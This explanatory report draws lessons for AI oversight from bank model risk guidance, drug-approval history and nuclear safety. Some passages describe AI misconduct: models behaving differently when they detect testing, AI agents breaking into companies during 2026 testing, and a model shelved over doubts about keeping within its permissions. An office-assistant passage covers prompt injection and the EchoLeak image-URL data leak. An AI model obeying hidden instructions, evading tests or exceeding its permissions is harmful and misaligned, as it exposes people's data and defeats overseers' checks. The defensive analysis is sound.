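Banks have long used statistical models they know are imperfect, for instance to estimate how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, sets out how banks should manage such models.

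Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a new type of business loan will default. Experts independent of the model's developers question its data and assumptions, and they need enough standing in the bank to force changes. The guidance calls this effective challenge. If the bank urgently needs the model before that work is finished, it can limit the model's use, perhaps to loans below £50,000. It can also make a conservative adjustment and plan for 3% of loans to default, because the model's data come from years without a recession. The bank keeps comparing predictions with results. If 35 of the first 1,000 borrowers default instead of the predicted 20, it increases the adjustment or rebuilds the model.

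The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Banks should also consider their models together, because several may share a weakness. This advice would suit any organisation with many AI tools that run on one supplier's model.

Parts of this approach are hard to apply to generative AI. A bank can add a percentage point to a default rate, but it can't make a paragraph of advice safer with a similar adjustment. Somebody also has to judge whether the advice was good, whereas defaults are easy to count. The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

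Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had started asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

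In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative AI and agents. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure and on how much the system can do by itself, not on how advanced it is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

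*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Banks now have a better idea of what examiners may ask, but they have no standard for judging whether their answers are good enough.

### An office assistant that reads records and sends email

The OCC's principle is useful outside banking. Suppose a medical practice wants an AI assistant to read patients' records and answer their emails. The assistant might give a patient wrong information or send one patient's record to another. It might also follow instructions to forward records that an outsider has hidden in an email, an attack known as prompt injection.

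Testing can reduce the first two risks. The practice could test the assistant on 1,500 old emails and correct any faults. If a fresh set of 1,500 then produces no misdirected record, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2%. At 200 emails a day over 250 working days, that could still mean up to 100 misdirected records a year. Testing gives much less assurance against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until it works.

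The practice could instead let the assistant draft replies but not send them. It could also restrict the assistant to the record of the patient it is answering, once staff have confirmed the patient's identity. The email and records software has to enforce both limits, because telling the assistant to obey them would add another behaviour to test.

| Risk | Testing on old emails | No permission to send | Access to one record only |
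|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information in a reply | Reduces it | Lets staff check first | No effect |
| One patient's record goes to another | Reduces it | Lets staff check first | Removes it |
| Hidden instructions make the assistant email records to an outsider | Gives little assurance | Removes it, unless staff send the draft | Limits the loss to one record |

An AI assistant can leak data even if it does not have permission to send email. In 2025, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant put private data in the web address of an image, and the data would reach the attacker when the user's software loaded the image. The attack worked without the assistant sending an email or the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the practice would still need to ask its supplier whether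 the assistant can load images or open web pages.

The limits also take up staff time. If someone spends 30 seconds checking each draft, 200 drafts a day take 100 minutes. The practice might reasonably let the assistant send appointment reminders by itself, using a fixed template with no medical details, and require human approval for everything else.

### The cost for small organisations

Testing costs much the same whatever the size of the buyer. If a proper trial costs £20,000, a hospital group with 10,000 staff pays £2 per employee, while a medical practice with ten staff pays £2,000 per employee. American bank supervisors make some allowance for size. The April guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats that community banks do not have to validate their models every year, which saves them money but does not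 make their models more reliable.

Small organisations also learn less from a trial. With 48 classrooms, the Sierra Leone estimate had a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of classrooms, so a trial in a school with four classrooms would have a margin of about 0.8 (0.23 × √12). The school could not reliably distinguish a gain like Sierra Leone's from a loss like the American university's.

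Organisations of any size can take some precautions. Withholding a permission from an AI system may only require changing a setting, and a school can check within weeks whether students are using an AI tutor at all. To find out whether the tutor helps students learn, small schools would do better to run a trial together, perhaps through their district, and negotiate one contract that gives them all the right to test. A joint trial mainly measures the average effect, so a school with many struggling students should ask for those students' results separately.

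## What does the history of medicines regulation teach?

Randomised trials became routine in medicine partly because American law came to require them. Before 1938, a company in the United States could sell a new drug without testing it on anyone. Congress changed the rules twice, each time after a disaster and before scientists had agreed exactly what counted as good evidence.

### Sulfanilamide and proof of safety

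Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. A few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995) counts 105 deaths from the mixture.

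Selling an untested poison was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The FDA could not have seized it if the label had read "solution". Inspectors and local officials retrieved all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The company's owner denied responsibility, saying he could not have foreseen the deaths. The law had not required him to look for the danger.

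A bill to replace the old drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the law. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it in 1938. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" instead of listing specific tests, so companies had to do more as methods improved.

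### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

The 1938 law let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

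Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but the company had given it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. No law required the company to get permission for this.

In 1962 Congress closed that gap and added a requirement to show that a drug works. Although thalidomide had been a failure of safety, senators were already concerned about useless drugs, and the scandal gave their stalled bill the votes it needed. The requirement also makes safety easier to judge, because almost every drug harms somebody and a regulator cannot decide whether the harm is acceptable without knowing the benefit.

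| Period | What a company had to show before selling | If the FDA did nothing | Testing on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1938 | Nothing | The company could sell | No permission needed |
| 1938 to 1962 | Safety | The company could sell after a waiting period | No permission needed |
| After 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | The company could not sell | The FDA can stop a trial |

The 1962 law called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the FDA did not define them in detail until 1970. Meanwhile, it had outside experts review the drugs that had entered the market since 1938. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, and experience alone had not shown them to be ineffective.

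Anthropic's 2024 policy shifted the burden of proof in a similar way, but the company still judges its own evidence, which drug makers have not been able to do since 1938.

### How trial phases limit exposure

Researchers usually test a drug on animals first and then on people in three phases. The last column of this table comes from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body, which analysed drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

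| Stage | Who takes the drug | What researchers learn | What stops it | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate | Serious reactions | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | Too little benefit or too much harm | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it does better than a placebo or existing treatment | Clear harm, or little chance of success | 58% |
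| Regulator's review | Nobody new | Whether the evidence is good enough | Rejection | 91% |

Only about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. All the drugs that entered trials had looked promising in the laboratory, so laboratory results are a weak guide to what a drug will do in patients. AI testers have no comparable figure because nobody keeps a systematic record of how often a reassuring test result turns out to be wrong.

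Phased clinical trials limit harm by exposing few people to a drug while little is known about it. If a drug kills one in 100 people who take it, a trial of 50 people will cause 0.5 deaths on average, while giving it to 200,000 people would cause 2,000.

The timing of exposure also matters. In 2006 researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men, minutes apart. All six survived, but they suffered organ failure even though the dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that had seemed safe in animals. If the researchers had treated one man and waited a day, they would have spared the other five. European guidance now recommends such a gap.

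Even a successful phase 3 trial can miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, which they may not notice. These people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The FDA had approved both drugs only for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some less severe ones that caused symptoms, but doctors used them much more widely. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

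The trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and used a portable recorder to see whether the extra beats decreased. The drugs worked by this measure in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75%.

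Only these 1,727 patients entered the main comparison. The researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which they were getting. In April 1989 an independent safety board examined the interim results for encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs. These are the final counts:

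| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of these patients, but those who kept taking them were more than twice as likely to die.

Nobody had noticed this in ordinary practice, and it took a trial with a placebo group to reveal it. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients gave no indication of the danger. Heart attack survivors often die of heart problems, so no single death looked suspicious. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months, instead of 0.7 without them, and could not tell that difference from bad luck.

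Moricizine had not shown the same harm, so the researchers continued to study it in a second trial. In the first trial they had randomised patients only after the initial period of treatment, so the comparison could not include deaths during that period. In the second they also randomised patients for the first 14 days. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it, and the researchers stopped this trial early too. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance.

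### What the trial means for benchmark scores

The extra heartbeats were a surrogate measure, as AI test scores are. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate from international guidelines for drug trials: a plausible biological link to the outcome, data showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome in groups of patients, and trials showing that when a treatment changes the surrogate, the outcome changes accordingly. Extra heartbeats had a plausible link to death and predicted it, but before 1989 nobody had tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

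AI safety benchmarks are mostly in the same position. A model that cheats less in tests will plausibly cheat less at work, and a comparison of existing models might confirm this, but that comparison would not show that training a model to score better makes it safer. Peralice's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that a model's score can improve without its behaviour elsewhere changing.

A developer could run a similar trial by randomly giving some customers a model with the new safety training and others the same model without it, then counting failures in real work. If the training halved a failure rate of 2%, a trial with about 2,300 sessions in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a failure that happens once in a million sessions, each group would need about 47 million sessions. A large developer has that much traffic, but it would also need a reliable way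 to recognise the failures, whereas the heart researchers only had to count deaths.

The parallel also leaves out one weakness of AI tests. The drugs suppressed the extra beats whether or not the patient was being recorded, and did harm in some other way, whereas a model may suppress bad behaviour only when it detects that it is being tested.

Surrogates can also make a good treatment look bad. *Getting It Right* describes a trial of intensive diabetes treatment in 1,441 patients, in which researchers watched for tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, which are associated with loss of sight. The bulges increased at first, which might have led the researchers to stop the trial, but the treatment protected patients' sight over the longer term. AI tests can err in this direction too, as Hsu and Arnesen found when OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests than in use.

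### Approval before the final evidence

Regulators kept using surrogates after 1989 because waiting to measure the real benefit can take a long time. *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* explains that surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. In 1992, with people dying of AIDS while trials ran, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but the company normally has to confirm the benefit afterwards.

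Trials to confirm that a drug works often finish late. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found that 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but it stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, government inspectors found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these drugs had at least one trial past its original completion date.

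Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. A developer that releases an AI model on provisional evidence has the same incentive, so a promise to study the model later is worth more if it comes with a deadline and a fixed consequence for missing it.

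### Rofecoxib and monitoring after approval

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to cause fewer stomach problems than older painkillers. In a trial published the next year, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

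A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Of the roughly 1,300 patients in each group, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had events such as heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

Before 2007, drug safety monitoring relied heavily on doctors reporting suspected side effects. These reports work well for unusual harms, like the limb defects that thalidomide caused, but badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, because a doctor who sees an older patient have a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches the medical and insurance records of at least 100 million people, so that analysts can compare people who take a drug with people who don't.

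Like doctors' reports, public databases of AI incidents can miss a rise in a problem that is already common. If an AI system raises the rate of ordinary billing errors from 2% to 3%, no single error will look unusual. To detect the increase, somebody will have to compare organisations that use the system with similar ones that don't.

### Planning changes in advance

Unlike a drug, software changes after approval. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks each could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan when it authorises the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The 2022 law that established these plans makes them optional, although Gasser and colleagues describe them as a requirement.

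Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining twice a year on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a set of images the developers have never seen, with no more false alarms than the old version. If a version failed, the company would keep the old one. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

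A commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator wants to combine advance permission with learning from use. It has recommended provisional approvals for new AI medical devices, modelled on the L-plates that learner drivers display. Manufacturers would have to show that a device is safe in real use before getting full approval, and keep monitoring it for changes in behaviour (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*).

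A change plan could cover routine updates to a general-purpose model, such as a new filter or a correction to how it handles medical questions. Such a plan would work less well for a new frontier model, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

### Proposals for drug-style approval of AI

OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes him as saying that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least the same requirement. The site also reports that OpenAI had shelved its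 latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. Under Hinton's proposal, a company would also have to convince a regulator before selling such a model.

The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Yet in September David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting that the United States would oppose an "FDA for AI". He said that approving a medicine can take years, while AI companies introduce new models every two months, and that existing laws already cover harms such as fraud and defective products (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026).

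The administration had also considered an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Such a body could probably hire specialists and change its tests faster than a government agency, but it would depend on the companies it judges.

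Sacks has a point about delay. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, though critics replied that the decline had begun earlier. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are also harder to count than patients killed by a bad one. But approval need not take years for every kind of risk. OpenAI took less than four weeks to settle its doubts about Astra's hacking ability, and outsiders could have reviewed that evidence. Companies also choose how often to release new models.

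### Where the comparison fails

The FDA approves a particular drug at a particular dose for a particular illness. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. In 2024 Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if simply copied, partly because the product is hard to define. The difference is one of degree, because doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, as they did with encainide and flecainide.

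Randomised trials also apply only partly to AI. Schools can test an AI tutor by randomly assigning students to use it, but researchers can't run a similar trial to measure whether a chatbot increases terrorist attacks.

The difference in who gets hurt is more serious. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and trial participants have agreed to the risk. A model can also harm people who have never used it, such as the customers of the companies that AI agents broke into in 2026. A trial with 50 patients puts roughly 50 people at risk, but if a model is released to 50 users, one of them could in principle use it to start an epidemic.

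Supporters of drug-style approval can reply that its two main principles do not depend on these features. A legislature can require a company to prove its case whether the product is a pill or a model, and a company can release either in stages. They are right about the burden of proof, but their argument for staged release holds only when harm grows with the number of users. If a single user could cause a disaster, the choice of users matters more than their number, and some abilities may be too dangerous to give even to a small group.

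Moving the burden of proof also leaves open what counts as proof. The 1938 standard would be much easier to apply to AI than the 1962 one. A regulator could already require developers to test with "all methods reasonably applicable", including large computing budgets and outside attackers, and could block a release if they had not. It could not require controlled trials showing that a model will not cause a rare catastrophe, because nobody knows how to run them. Approval under the 1938 standard would also be weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for drugs in 1938. A simple animal test would have exposed the poison in the elixir, but a model may pass a test because it detects that it is being tested.

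Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count drug harms, so drug regulators at first lacked the advantages they now have over AI regulators. But the 1938 law worked tolerably well before most of those systems existed, because toxicologists could already detect many poisons.

Proposals that require approval only before release also leave out the drug system's controls on testing. American drug companies must submit their plans to the FDA before they first test a drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a law that governed only release would not have prevented them. A closer copy of the drug system would have a regulator approve how a developer contains a model before anyone tests it with its safeguards switched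 off.

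## What does the history of nuclear safety teach?

Since the 1950s, American regulators have had to approve nuclear power reactors before they run. At the time, nobody could say how likely a serious accident was. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The experts it consulted guessed that the yearly chance of one at a large reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This 10,000-fold range was no help in deciding whether to license a plant, so the AEC relied on methods that could be used without knowing the probability of an accident.

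### Licensing without a probability

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls these methods the "three D's": design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth.

A design basis accident is one that engineers must show a plant would survive. The usual example is a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. The engineers assume that the plant loses outside electricity at the same moment and that one part of the emergency cooling system fails in the worst possible place. The design passes if the calculated fuel temperature stays below a fixed limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of analysis deterministic because it ends in a pass or a fail and does not estimate how often pipes break.

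Engineers also leave wide margins in case their calculations are wrong. American rules require the fuel's metal casing to stay below 1,204°C in such an accident. The metal melts only at about 1,850°C, but it turns brittle sooner, so the real margin is smaller than those figures suggest. In 2001, Sandia National Laboratories pressurised a quarter-scale model of a concrete containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor, until it burst at more than three times its design pressure.

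Distance was another protection. A 1950 rule of thumb set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need a radius of about 17 miles. The AEC later accepted much shorter distances for plants with containment buildings.

Defence in depth combines several protections. Radioactive material has to get through the fuel's casing, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building before it can escape. If it does escape, distance and evacuation plans protect people.

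These methods work without a probability because each protects against many causes at once. A containment building holds back steam whether corrosion or an earthquake broke the pipe, and distance protects a city even from an accident that nobody foresaw. But somebody still has to judge, without a number, which accidents are probable enough to plan for, and that judgement can be wrong. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor regulation, a task force found in 1967 that a melting core could breach the containment building. Regulators could no longer treat the building as an independent last barrier, so they put more effort into preventing meltdowns. They then needed to know how reliable the cooling systems were.

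### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Engineers often set out these failures in an event tree, which starts with one thing going wrong and shows what happens if each safety system works or fails.

Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years, a 5% chance each year. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, batteries run the cooling for a few hours, and there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the batteries run out.

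| Generators | Power restored in time? | Result | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 × 0.9996 = 0.04998 |
| Both fail | Yes | Safe | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 = 0.000018 |
| Both fail | No | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 |

Core damage by this route should happen once in 500,000 years. Engineers can get the 2% chance of generator failure from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If a flat battery makes a generator fail 0.8% of the time, a blocked fuel line 0.7% and a valve left shut 0.5%, the total is about 2%. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of routes to core damage.

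The weakest number in the tree is 0.0004, the chance that both generators fail. It comes from multiplying 0.02 by 0.02, which is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance that both fail is then

(0.1 × 0.02) + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.002 + 0.000324 = 0.002324

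That is almost six times as high, and core damage now happens once in 86,000 years. A third identical generator would hardly help. It would cut the chance of losing all the generators 50-fold if failures were independent, but only by about 14% if the shared causes stop all three. A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam would help much more, because bad diesel fuel cannot stop it.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire in a room full of cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Staff found another way to keep the core covered with water. Systems that looked separate in the plant's design had failed together because their cables ran through the same room.

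### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had begun the first large probabilistic assessment in 1972, to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on the industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published it that October. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. In its press release, the NRC said that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

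After a member of Congress complained about the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed poor data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and questionable statistics. It also found that the study's staff had evaded some sound criticism, and that the executive summary described the study poorly and made reactors look safer than the analysis justified.

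The group nevertheless praised the method as a substantial advance. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But the commission supported wider use of probabilistic assessment. NRC staff could use it to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. The NRC would also send the Lewis report to anyone who asked for a copy of the study.

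*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disputed that the study had dangerously understated the risk, arguing that it had probably overstated the risk and could have understated it by a factor of four at most. EPRI is a research institute funded by electricity companies, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, some water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

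Reactor licensing had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more, and Three Mile Island involved both. The American Nuclear Society's history credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. The accident did support the study's ranking of dangers, but not its estimate that each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year. American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only a 2% chance of a meltdown by that date, which suggests that either the country had been unlucky or the estimate was too low.

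The operators' mistake also points to a lasting weakness of such studies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has argued that the studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows.

### Ranges, goals and near misses

In 1990 the NRC published a new assessment of five plants, in which it took the Lewis group's criticism seriously. Where data were lacking, the analysts asked panels of outside experts for ranges and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. For accidents that start inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the 90% range for the chance of core damage was about one in 150,000 to one in 7,700 a year, a 19-fold spread. Earthquake risk was even harder to estimate. The average estimate for Surry differed about fivefold depending on which of two expert groups judged how often strong earthquakes occur.

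The NRC set safety goals in 1986, before it had these ranges. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. If the yearly risk of a fatal accident from all other causes is 5 in 10,000, a plant may add 5 in 10 million. The goals guide the commission's rules but are not legal limits for individual plants. They show that a regulator can decide how much risk is acceptable while its measurements are still poor. AI developers could do the same, although none did in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

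The NRC also learned to learn more from near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In 2026, OpenAI lost its early warning about its agents' messages in much the same way.

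The Lewis group had recommended analysing such near misses, and the NRC began doing so systematically after Three Mile Island. Its analysts enter the actual events into the event tree and calculate how close the plant came to core damage. In the example above, suppose that outside power fails and only one of the two generators starts. If failures are independent, the chance that this event would have led to core damage was 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500. Allowing for shared causes would make it higher.

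In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but NRC analysts put the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000, 120 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for an average reactor.

### Estimated and observed accidents

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one. Three accidents have severely damaged the core of a large commercial reactor: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

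Three accidents do not refute the 1975 estimate. When one accident is expected, chance alone produces three or more about 8% of the time. With so few accidents, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300, which includes the estimate. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately would give a worse record, but they failed for the same reason, so they are not independent evidence. The count also leaves out several early or smaller reactors in which some fuel melted.

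The record is much more useful for refuting extreme claims. If the risk were one in a million, the chance of three such accidents in this time would be about one in 750,000. But the record averages many designs and decades. Chernobyl's reactor was very different from American ones, and the Reactor Safety Study made no estimate for it. A plant's owner cannot use the average to show that a particular plant is safe today.

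### The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British law requires an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Touzet and colleagues explain that this means adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. People can apply this test without an accurate estimate of the total risk. It comes from a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner.

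If a serious accident at a plant has a yearly chance of one in 50,000 and would cost £50 billion, counting the value of lives, the average loss is £1 million a year. An extra pump that halves the risk is then worth £500,000 a year, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it if it cost £2 million a year. The British duty favours safety more strongly. In evidence to a public inquiry in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested that for the highest risks to the public, a cost might have to be ten times the benefit before it was grossly disproportionate. By that standard, the operator would have to pay up to £5 million a year for the pump.

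The operator makes this argument in its safety case, which it must review thoroughly every ten years because a protection that was impracticable when the plant opened may have become cheap. The calculation depends on an estimate of the risk, and an operator that underestimates it will conclude that fewer protections are worth their cost. The regulator therefore expects operators to follow recognised good practice whatever the result of the calculation.

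A similar duty would suit AI developers. Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the year's break-ins occurred. A regulator could ask what it would cost to check 2%, or all of it. To justify not doing so, the company would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm. Good practice is harder to identify in AI, but the best of developers' published commitments would be a reasonable starting point.

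### Inspection by other operators

In December 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work. They grade the plant, and the grade affects what its owner pays for insurance. Chief executives see the grades of one another's plants at a private meeting.

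The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators believed that another meltdown at any plant could close every plant. They also had little reason to hide good ideas from each other, since most were local monopolies and did not compete for customers. But embarrassment did not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then pressed the owner's board hard, and several senior executives left.

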